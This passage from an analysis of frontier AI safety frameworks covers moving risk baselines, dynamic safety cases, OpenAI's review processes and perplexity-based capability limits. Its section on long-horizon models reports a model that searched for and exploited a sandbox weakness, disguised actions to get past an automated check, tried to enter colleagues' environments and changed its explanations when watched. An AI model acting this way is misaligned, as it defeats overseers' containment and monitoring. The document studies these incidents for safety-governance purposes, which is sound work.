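That wording dates from April 2025 and may no longer apply. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it did so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates from 2023. The company kept using the framework in the meantime, designating Astra its first "Critical" model on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*) and giving GPT-6 Cyber the same rating on 5 November (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The capability levels were therefore still in use in November, but it is unclear whether the competitor clause will survive the rewrite.

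As written, the clause could allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards substantially. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of misuse attempts and a rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could reduce its own figure to 51% and still be the more protective of the two, even though the share of attempts getting through would rise from 1% to 49%. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether an increase is "meaningful".

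In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public announcement at that step. Elsewhere, the framework uses fixed baselines. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021, and the levels for AI self-improvement refer to researchers' productivity and the pace of progress in 2024. In effect, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide when a model needs strong safeguards and can use a moving one to decide how strong they must be.

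The other policies were less explicit in October 2025. Google DeepMind could adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security. Microsoft considered what a model offered beyond "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon's thresholds for weapons and hacking referred to help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". That might include rival models, though Amazon gave internet search as its example.

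Meta took the baseline approach furthest, with a critical threshold that a model met only if the feared scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither meets the threshold, because the scenario could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

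### When matching a rival adds risk

Before a company can lower its safeguards on these grounds, it has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do any of this reliably. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, and assessing a rival's model is harder. Rivals also keep some safeguards confidential, and outsiders can't detect all of them by testing the finished product. A company under commercial pressure has reasons to overrate its own protections and underrate its competitor's, so its mistakes will probably favor lowering safeguards.

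Even with perfect information, the example of the 100 criminals depends on 95 of them switching. They would have to know that the rival's model could help them and be able to use it. Running a downloadable model can take hardware and skill that a chatbot doesn't require. If only 60 could switch, withholding the model would prevent 40 attacks instead of 5. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable, and they think attackers would probably gain something by combining two models.

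The substitution argument hardly works for accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice and a second company drops its protections, the second company's users are exposed too, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. The same goes for loss of control. If one badly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2% if they act independently, before counting any harm they might do together.

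Other industries rarely accept this kind of excuse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has had more fatal crashes. They do find similar reasoning in virus research, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may add little risk, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation. A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, attacks the idea by describing a virus laboratory with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% a year. Few people would accept that risk just because other laboratories were equally careless.

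The post's author also assumed that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* disagreed, with an example in which three developers are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. With two of them at work, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.2² = 96%,

and with all three it is

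1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

The third developer therefore adds 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The commenter's arithmetic is right, but it also gives a good reason not to rely on marginal risk alone. Each of the three developers adds only 3.2 points, so all three would pass under a 5-point limit even though catastrophe was nearly certain. Their marginal risks add up to less than 10 points, which leaves most of the risk unattributed to any developer.

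Courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause the disease. Every mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems hold them all liable. An AI company might likewise struggle to defend itself if it recognised a risk, guarded against it and then weakened its safeguards because a rival had none.

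### How small steps add up

A moving baseline causes trouble even when every developer measures accurately and acts in good faith. Suppose a rule allows each release to add 10% to the risk that existed just before it. If the starting risk is R₀, the risk after n releases can reach

R₀ × 1.1ⁿ.

If each release can raise the risk by a tenth over the release before it, the risk can reach about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases, 6.7 times after twenty, and more than ten times after 25. The developer can still truthfully claim in every safety case that the new model raised the risk by no more than a tenth.

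The permitted risk can rise faster when developers measure against each other's models. If five companies each release two models a year and compare each model with the riskiest situation so far, the risk can go up by ten steps in one year. A company can also get a large increase approved by dividing it up. An upgrade that multiplied the risk by 2.6 would fail the test as a single release, but would pass each time if it were split into ten releases.

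Alaga and Chen warn that each model may seem safe enough on its own while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic and distinguish it from a race to the bottom, which can happen suddenly. In a race to the bottom, one company drops its safeguards and the others follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible company sets the standard. Companies' different rules can also interact. Meta, for instance, considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold. If it accepts weaker safeguards for those benefits, a competitor that looks only at the resulting baseline may weaken its own safeguards without offering comparable benefits.

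Ziosi and colleagues add that established safety industries assess risk before and after safeguards against a stable baseline, while AI developers use several different baselines that shift over time. They worry that this creates a false sense of safety, and they list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that allows comparison between companies and shows when risk is building up across the industry. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, also warned of "risk creep" in its June 2025 report on risk thresholds and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonised practices.

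These calculations show what a rule permits, but actual risk could rise more slowly or fall. A moving baseline is harmless, or even useful, if the permitted increase is zero. European transport regulators have such a principle, known by its French initials as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. The standard rises as trains get safer. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often joins older models that people can still use. Ten models can therefore cause more accidents in total than one, even if each is no more dangerous than the last.

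### Freezing the baseline or capping the total

The simplest repair is to freeze the baseline at a particular date. If every model may exceed the risk of 2021 by at most 10%, the tenth release gets the same allowance as the first and the increases no longer compound. A frozen baseline also makes a series of small increases easier to detect. Suppose a test can reliably detect only increases of 15% or more. It would miss every 10% step against a moving baseline, but with a frozen one it would catch the second step, because the risk would then be 21% above the start.

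As with a fixed limit, though, the developer has to count the risk from everything now in service, including older models, because ten models that each add a tenth of the 2021 risk can together double it.

A frozen baseline also gets harder to use over time. To measure what novices could do with the tools of 2021, researchers need people who are willing to work without AI and whose skills haven't been shaped by it. Attackers and defences also change, so part of any difference from 2021 will have nothing to do with the model. The developer also can't argue substitution, even when the argument is sound. In the table above, a model that adds 1 in a million to today's risk would still be counted as adding 34 in a million.

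*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes scoring a model by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, where 1 represents the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. The scale shifts as the leading systems advance, which the paper presents as an advantage. A shifting scale helps a supervisor find the models that stand out today, but it doesn't help anyone track total risk. If a new system doubles the highest level of autonomy, an older model's score halves even though that model can do just as much damage as before.

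A cap on total risk limits the build-up directly and can work alongside a limit on each step. Suppose each release may add up to 10% to the current risk, but total risk may never exceed twice the frozen baseline. If seven releases each add the full 10%, risk reaches 1.95 times the baseline. An eighth such increase would take it to 2.14 times, so the eighth release has to add less than 3%, or somebody has to reduce risk elsewhere.

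Few developers could apply such a cap today. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that no company expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. Nearly every company scored below 10% on defining any risk tolerance, and the highest score was Meta's 22%. *CENTRY* (2026) offers one way to begin. It defines risk as the expected amount of harm over a set period and limits how much each component of an AI system may contribute. But these limits cover only a single system, and Alaga and Chen are worried about risk building up across the industry.

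A cap on the industry's total risk also revives the original argument for measuring marginal risk. If a careless company uses up all the remaining room under the cap, a careful one may have to withhold a model that adds almost no risk, while the careless company's model stays on sale. Only someone with authority over both companies can prevent that. A developer acting alone can at least limit the combined risk of its own models, measured against a frozen baseline, and publish that figure alongside the one measured against today's world. Outsiders could then see when many small increases had added up to a large one.

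Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which baseline they use and to be more open about what drives the risk. They also recommend preparing to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Those preparations have to start early because some increases are permanent. Once a company has published a dangerous model's weights, every later post-AI baseline includes that model, which makes later releases look a little safer by comparison.

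## Safety cases updated throughout a system's life

A frozen baseline or a cap gives a developer something to compare its risk with, but someone still has to notice when a model already in service no longer meets that standard. One way is to use a dynamic safety case, which the developer monitors and revises for as long as people use the system. The top claim stays the same, but the evidence, arguments and scope can change as long as together they still support it.

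The top claim has to stay fixed because a developer could otherwise fix a failed safety case by weakening the claim. Suppose a company has to show that a chatbot's yearly risk of a mass-casualty event is below 1 in 10,000, and new evidence puts the risk at 3 in 10,000. The company could reduce the risk by improving its misuse filter or giving the model to fewer people. It could also raise the limit to 5 in 10,000, and the case would succeed again without making the public any safer. Raising the limit may occasionally be right, but that decision is separate from updating a safety case and needs its own rules.

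Scope is harder to handle, because the top claim usually refers to it. After a failure, a company might change "releasing this model to the public is acceptably safe" to "letting 200 employees use this model is acceptably safe". That revision is honest if the company withdraws the model from everyone else, but not if the safety case merely stops covering a use that continues, such as customers connecting their own tools. A developer should narrow the scope only as far as it narrows the actual use.

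### Linking claims to measurements

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep a safety case up to date throughout a system's life. Developers in other industries typically write a safety case before deployment and seldom update it, partly because updating by hand is expensive. The proposed Dynamic Safety Case Management System, which combines two methods from the self-driving car industry, would automate some of that work.

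One approach is a checkable safety argument, which software can compare with the current state of the system. If a claim refers to version 3 of a model and version 4 is in service, the software can flag the mismatch without anyone rereading the document.

The other is the safety performance indicator, which UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends. An indicator is a measured quantity tied to a particular claim, with a preset bound. When the measurement crosses the bound, the claim may no longer hold. A figure that a company tracks about its product becomes a safety performance indicator only once someone has decided which claim it bears on and what value would cast doubt on that claim.

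Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the system on a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities. The table below illustrates the idea with claims from the cyber tree described earlier. The indicators and most of the bounds are invented, but the 10% figure comes from Buhl and colleagues' chatbot example.

| Claim | Indicator | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores below the apprentice line | Score on the hacking puzzles, rerun every month | A score within 5 points of the line |
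| The testers drew out everything an attacker could get | Gap between the best score outsiders report and the developer's own | A gap of more than 3 points |
| The tests describe the model in service | Training compute added since the tests | More than 10% of the original |
| The list of attacks includes the easiest routes to serious harm | Confirmed attacks by a method missing from the list | One attack |

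Suppose an outside team publishes a score 6 points above the developer's. The gap exceeds its bound, so the system marks the claim about the testers as doubtful. It can then follow the tree upward and mark every claim that depends on that one, including the top claim. The branch about new kinds of attack is unaffected, so reviewers can leave it alone.

People then have to decide what the breach means. If the outside team made a mistake, the claim still holds. If its result is sound, the developer can rerun the tests with the same tools. The top claim is restored if the new score is below the apprentice line, but if the score is above it, the developer can no longer argue inability and needs a different argument.

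Cârlan and colleagues also suggest ways to connect the system to a company's governance, so that the people who make safety-critical decisions know the current state of the case. Otherwise, the staff who see the breach may lack the authority to withdraw the product.

Their demonstration suggests that developers can attach measurements to the claims in a realistic template. But because it was a demonstration on a template and not a trial on a model in service, it can't tell anyone how often the indicators would catch a real problem, or how often they would raise a false alarm. False alarms could be a serious difficulty. If a company has 50 independent indicators and each has a 1% chance per week of crossing its bound by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is

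1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

A team that investigates a false alarm every two or three weeks will want to loosen the bounds. Loosening a bound that protects the top claim deserves as much scrutiny as any other change to the case.

Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring doesn't make up for a bad initial argument, particularly where the harm would be severe. The indicator in the last row of the table, for example, crosses its bound only after somebody has carried out an attack. That may be soon enough for a minor fraud, but for an attack on a power grid the developer needs indicators that change before an attack, such as the gap in test scores.

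### Arguing that an update is safe

Indicators help a developer catch unplanned changes, but the developer can argue for a planned change in advance. Lee and colleagues offer a reusable argument pattern for updates, in which the top claim is that system X remains acceptably safe after update U.

This claim depends on system X having been acceptably safe before the update. If the earlier case contained an undetected flaw, the new case has it too. "Acceptably safe" must also mean the same thing in both cases. If it comes to mean "about as safe as the last version", the risk can build up from one update to the next, as it does with a moving baseline.

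To support the claim, a developer has to work out what the update changes, which parts of the argument those changes affect, and which of the old evidence still describes the system. Engineers can often trace this in conventional machinery, but it is much harder with a neural network, because fine-tuning for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover these models' capabilities after training and can't yet explain their internal workings in causal terms. A developer that updates a model's coding skills therefore has to test whether its other behaviour has changed, rather than assert that it hasn't.

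Frequent updates also make it hard to collect enough evidence. Suppose a safety case claims that a model tries to get around its restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions. If monitors watch n sessions and see no attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To support the claim it needs

3 ÷ 1/10,000 = 30,000 clean sessions.

At 1,000 sessions a day, that takes a month. If the developer updates the model every two weeks and restarts the count each time, it never gets past 14,000 sessions, enough to support a rate of only about 1 in 4,700. The developer then has to update less often, test on a larger scale, or give a good reason for still counting sessions with the old version. The last option takes the least work, so reviewers should examine it closely.

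Lee and colleagues also propose shared tools for tracking updates. A "builder" would produce numbered versions of the safety case and update them after each round of tests. Government bodies or accredited outsiders would use a "validator" to check whether the case is complete and its evidence authentic. A "registry" would store the approved versions for overseers to compare. The registry could be especially useful against gradual drift, because a reviewer could compare the twentieth version with the first and see whether the top claim still meant the same thing.

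### Decisions before there is anything to test

Arguments about monitoring and updates usually start from a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues' objection to arguing for safety after training applies to them too. Feakins and colleagues criticise an influential framework by Clymer and colleagues for tying the safety case to a "deployment window", and find that later work on AI safety cases mostly covers development in limited detail.

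A safety case that covered a system's whole life would include choices made before and during development. During development, for example, developers might change the training to limit how much a model can help with chemical or biological weapons. For the earlier stage, Feakins and colleagues give the example of a new architecture that performs better but obscures the model's reasoning. Managers who weigh that risk at the design stage can still choose another architecture. If they wait until release, the people monitoring the model may be unable to read much of its reasoning.

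Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages, such as the "pretraining safety case" that Hilton and colleagues suggest. They argue that decisions at one stage affect the others, so a reviewer needs to assess the whole system. They have a point, but a company still has to decide whether to start training, let employees use the model, or release it, and it has different evidence each time. It could make those decisions separately within one safety case, as long as it reassesses dependent claims whenever a claim fails at one stage.

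All of this is compatible with a fixed top claim. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety case arguments into hard standards, because developers need the freedom to argue from their own circumstances. But in their account of risk management, developers set an acceptable level of risk. Developers can keep that level fixed while changing how they meet it.

### A case broken and rebuilt

In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group inside the company access to a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had just disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model behaved in ways the company's tests had missed.

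In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, should have blocked the upload. Earlier models in the same position had given up, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox and found one.

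In another incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. When an automated check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. It was open about this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

OpenAI's account doesn't present a written safety case for the model, but several claims that such a case would have needed turned out to be false. One was that the sandbox would contain the model. The evidence from earlier models was accurate, but those models stopped when they met an obstacle, so it didn't show whether the sandbox would contain a persistent one. Another was that checking each action separately was enough. A long series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to something no one would have approved. A third was that the tests resembled real use, but OpenAI had built them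 for models that worked over shorter periods.

The top claim, that these employees could use the model at acceptable risk, was no longer supported, and OpenAI paused access. The claim itself didn't need rewriting.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. In safety case terms, OpenAI replaced the evidence about testing, changed the argument to cover whole sessions instead of single actions, and kept the scope narrow.

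Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

This evidence reasonably supports limited use but only weakly supports wider use. OpenAI concedes that the model might not attempt the same misbehaviour in every replay, so a replay without an incident doesn't always mean that a safeguard worked. A small set of replays could also fail to reveal serious problems by chance. In a hypothetical set of 30 replays in which the model did misbehave and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be nearly 10%.

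The severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Little harm resulted, which supports a low rating if severity means damage done. Both cases look more worrying as evidence about what the model will attempt with broader access.

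OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt people less often. Each adjustment is an update in Lee and colleagues' sense, and the replay of the stricter version doesn't automatically support the looser one.

OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method was a faster way to train a small model, and its release hurt no one. A developer can prevent the next failure by revising its safety case, but it can't take back information that has already spread.

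### OpenAI's rules for training runs

In July, OpenAI models were also involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The long-running model had already escaped a sandbox. If several safety cases rest on the claim that a sandbox will hold, one breach should reopen all of them. A developer can do this quickly only if it has recorded which cases share the claim.

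OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this problem because a flaw that might invalidate one safety case triggers the plan to pause all related runs. According to 卜, the company also wants training to stop automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, which gives a busy team one less opportunity to put the alert off.

The guidelines also require a written dissent. Once the safety case is finished, someone else looks for flaws in it and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

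Individual vetoes make it harder to outvote a worried reviewer. If each of three reviewers had a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. In practice, they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they would all miss it more often. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend the veto to the board and members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds it alone.

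Several measures are meant to keep the process honest. The senior leader in charge of a run answers directly for its safety case, and safety counts in performance reviews. That gives leaders a reason to take the case seriously, but it could also lead them to play down a flaw. OpenAI plans to keep unalterable records of the models' actions and give auditors enough access to check the case. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments on the training process to find the cause, and the company would publish its conclusions.

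OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them. thezvi called them a good list to aspire to, but doubted that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is that a list of remaining risks includes only those somebody thought of. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Under that rule, the model's failed attempt to enter other employees' environments would count as an incident.

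### Reviews between stages

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November extend this process from research to internal use and release, and the safety argument has to change between those stages. During training, OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring, and gives the model no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Employees and customers need a model that can reach other systems, so isolation protects less once they are using it. The case then has to rely more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the product. Good behaviour in isolation therefore supports a different argument from the one needed for release.

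Monitoring matters at every stage, but its value depends on monitorability, meaning how reliably overseers can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If monitorability falls, an indicator can look acceptable while the risk grows. Suppose a model attempts something unsafe in 2.5 of every 10,000 sessions and the monitor catches 80% of these attempts. The developer sees 2 per 10,000. If a later model makes 10 attempts per 10,000 sessions and the monitor catches only 20%, the developer still sees 2, although there are four times as many attempts. Monitorability therefore needs its own indicator, with a bound that triggers a review if crossed.

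OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Its September guidelines also include not training on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Not training on it resembles the early decisions that Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover, because it affects what monitoring can reveal for the rest of the model's life.

The language on oversight is less firm. In the November account, determinations "may be reviewed" with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders can't tell from that wording which decisions a second body must examine. OpenAI has shown that it will delay when its evidence is thin, as it did in August when it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

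### Can a revised case justify anything?

A developer that rewrites its safety case after every failure will always have a case that fits the facts so far. When the model escapes, the developer adds a monitor and argues in the new case that the same escape can't happen again. If the model finds another way out, the developer repeats the process. The current version has no known flaw, but that isn't reassuring if the previous five also had none until they failed.

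David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, made a similar criticism when he left in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argued that OpenAI effectively guarantees failures by fixing problems only when they emerge. He contrasted this with the redundancy and planning in nuclear engineering and aviation.

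Safety engineers have an older name for part of the problem, "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a safety case becoming a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already wanted to do. They see the same worry in the AI researcher Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that in a good safety case, a developer gathers evidence about risk throughout development.

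The better reply to the objection is that a safety case with a fixed top claim and preset bounds can fail. A developer that has said in advance what would count against its case can't reinterpret the result so easily. Failure must also have consequences for the developer. OpenAI took its long-running model out of use while it rebuilt the safeguards, so it had to do without the model until it could support the claim again. If a model stays in service while its safety case is rewritten, the developer has much less reason to hurry or to reject a weak revision.

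The revised case should also pass tests that its writers didn't use to design the repair. Replaying old failures is a necessary check that a developer has fixed them, but it is easy to train a system to pass. OpenAI reports that improvement on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is encouraging, but a fresh set of long tasks, prepared by outsiders and kept from the training team, would be a more convincing check.

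Reviewers should count past failures, too. Say a developer's last ten safety cases all looked sound at approval, and three of them broke within a year. A reviewer reading the eleventh has good reason to start from a 30% chance that it also contains a serious flaw. If the case puts the yearly risk of disaster at 1 in 10,000, but the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were flawed, the reviewer's estimate is

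0.7 × 1/10,000 + 0.3 × 1/100 ≈ 31 in 10,000.

That is about 31 times the figure in the case. The developer can lower it by building a better record, but not by rewriting the latest document more persuasively. The developer should also decide in advance how many broken cases would end a project. OpenAI's July account does not include such a number for the long-running model.

This reply works only for failures that people can survive and study. If the first failure is a catastrophe, nobody will get the chance to revise the argument. For catastrophic risks, a developer has to learn from near misses and attempts to cause harm, under conditions in which the model can't do irreversible damage, and needs a strong argument before widening access.

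It also matters who decides that a revision is good enough. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and OpenAI described them as "complementing our safety cases", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company checking four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not do this in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The outside assessors could refute the third claim by confirming a single attempt.

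thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but considered the arrangement a retreat from Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

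## Step-by-step capability limits or an end state agreed first

Outside assessors can check whether a developer's claims about its current models are true, but they can't tell it how capable its models should eventually become. People who want to limit AI disagree about when anyone has to decide that.

Some people would set a limit on AI capability, hold development there until safety work catches up, and then raise the limit, without deciding on a final one in advance. OpenAI's leaders proposed this in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants development to continue, but more slowly, and he names no level at which it should stop. Others would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until there is wide agreement that developers can build it safely and that the public wants it.

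### What perplexity measures

Companies that share a limit need a common unit to measure it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first pretrain a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, then measure its perplexity on text they held back from training.

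At each point in the test, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator looks up the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

If a model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the actual next three tokens, its log-perplexity would be about 1.03. A model that was always certain and right would score 0, so lower is better.

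Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which the company relies on most to judge its progress. The probabilities in the table are geometric means, converted from these figures on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
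| Below 0.8 | Recent models | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | The model that began solving open mathematical problems | 47% | Groundbreaking results, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki prefers this number to ordinary tests because models outgrow most benchmarks within a few years, whereas OpenAI has tracked perplexity since its early models. The number also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. That matters to him because he thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027, as it suddenly did in mathematics. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

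He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses one. He also wants a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers promise not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He doesn't set the limit at 0.70 or any other value, and PYMNTS, a business news site, notes that he gives no date either.

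OpenAI's experience with Astra supports his choice of milestone. On one internal safety test, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for the previous model to 3.4% for Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. This improvement is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and the model changed its explanations when it detected that it was being watched.

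### Where perplexity falls short

One of the four weaknesses Pachocki lists in his own proposal is that scores from different companies are hard to compare. The companies train and test on different data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens, and its model scores 0.8 per token, or 200 in total. A second company's software splits the same file into 200 longer tokens. If its model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 200, but the score per token is 1.0, which would make the model look weaker than GPT-3.5.

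Dividing the total by the number of bytes fixes this, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies may need to report scores that way. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports that Microsoft has already published a score for one of its own models. It scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and splits text the same way. Few other companies could do that without OpenAI's help.

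Until now, research teams have tried to get perplexity as low as possible. A shared limit would also give developers close to it a reason to want a worse score. They could get one by testing on unfamiliar text or leaving some kinds of data out of training, so somebody outside the company would have to choose the test data and run the test.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.70. A developer therefore can't derive a perplexity limit from a risk limit the way Koessler and colleagues recommend for capability thresholds, and can only choose a score at which it would prefer to pause and examine the model.

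A more serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason before it answers makes it much more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. A company that reached the limit could keep the same pretrained model and continue improving it for years. This is presumably why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but the limit would then depend heavily on those measurements.

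Finally, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would cover half of the remaining distance if that floor is 0.60, but only a fifth if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger leaps.

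There are also doubts about the graph itself. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI held back only a small amount of data. He also mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for a change in how it splits up text. He still wants every developer to publish its scores, even if outsiders can at first compare only models from the same company. Ajeya Cotra, of METR, also supports tracking perplexity and basing limits on it. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, considers this much better than counting computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

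On this evidence, a sharp fall in perplexity is a good reason to test a model more carefully, but a model may be more dangerous than the last one even if its perplexity hasn't changed.

### Limits that can rise

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Besides the limits on how far AI may surpass people, they propose requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think perplexity, alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for those thresholds. To pass the first, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models.

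The limits can rise with safeguards and human capabilities, but Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far superintelligence should eventually exceed human intelligence. In an accompanying post, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) prints in full, Altman expects society will have to decide this "soon". He also calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

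OpenAI wants other companies to adopt the same standards because it doesn't want caution to put it at a disadvantage. Altman and Brockman write that they paused the training and evaluation of their most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the essay, Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Ana Maria Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

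Downes is right about the last limit but too harsh about the first. If developers really couldn't go further without a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and nobody managed to build one, they would have to stop. But a company could currently endorse both of OpenAI's principles without changing any of its plans, because they set no numerical limit.

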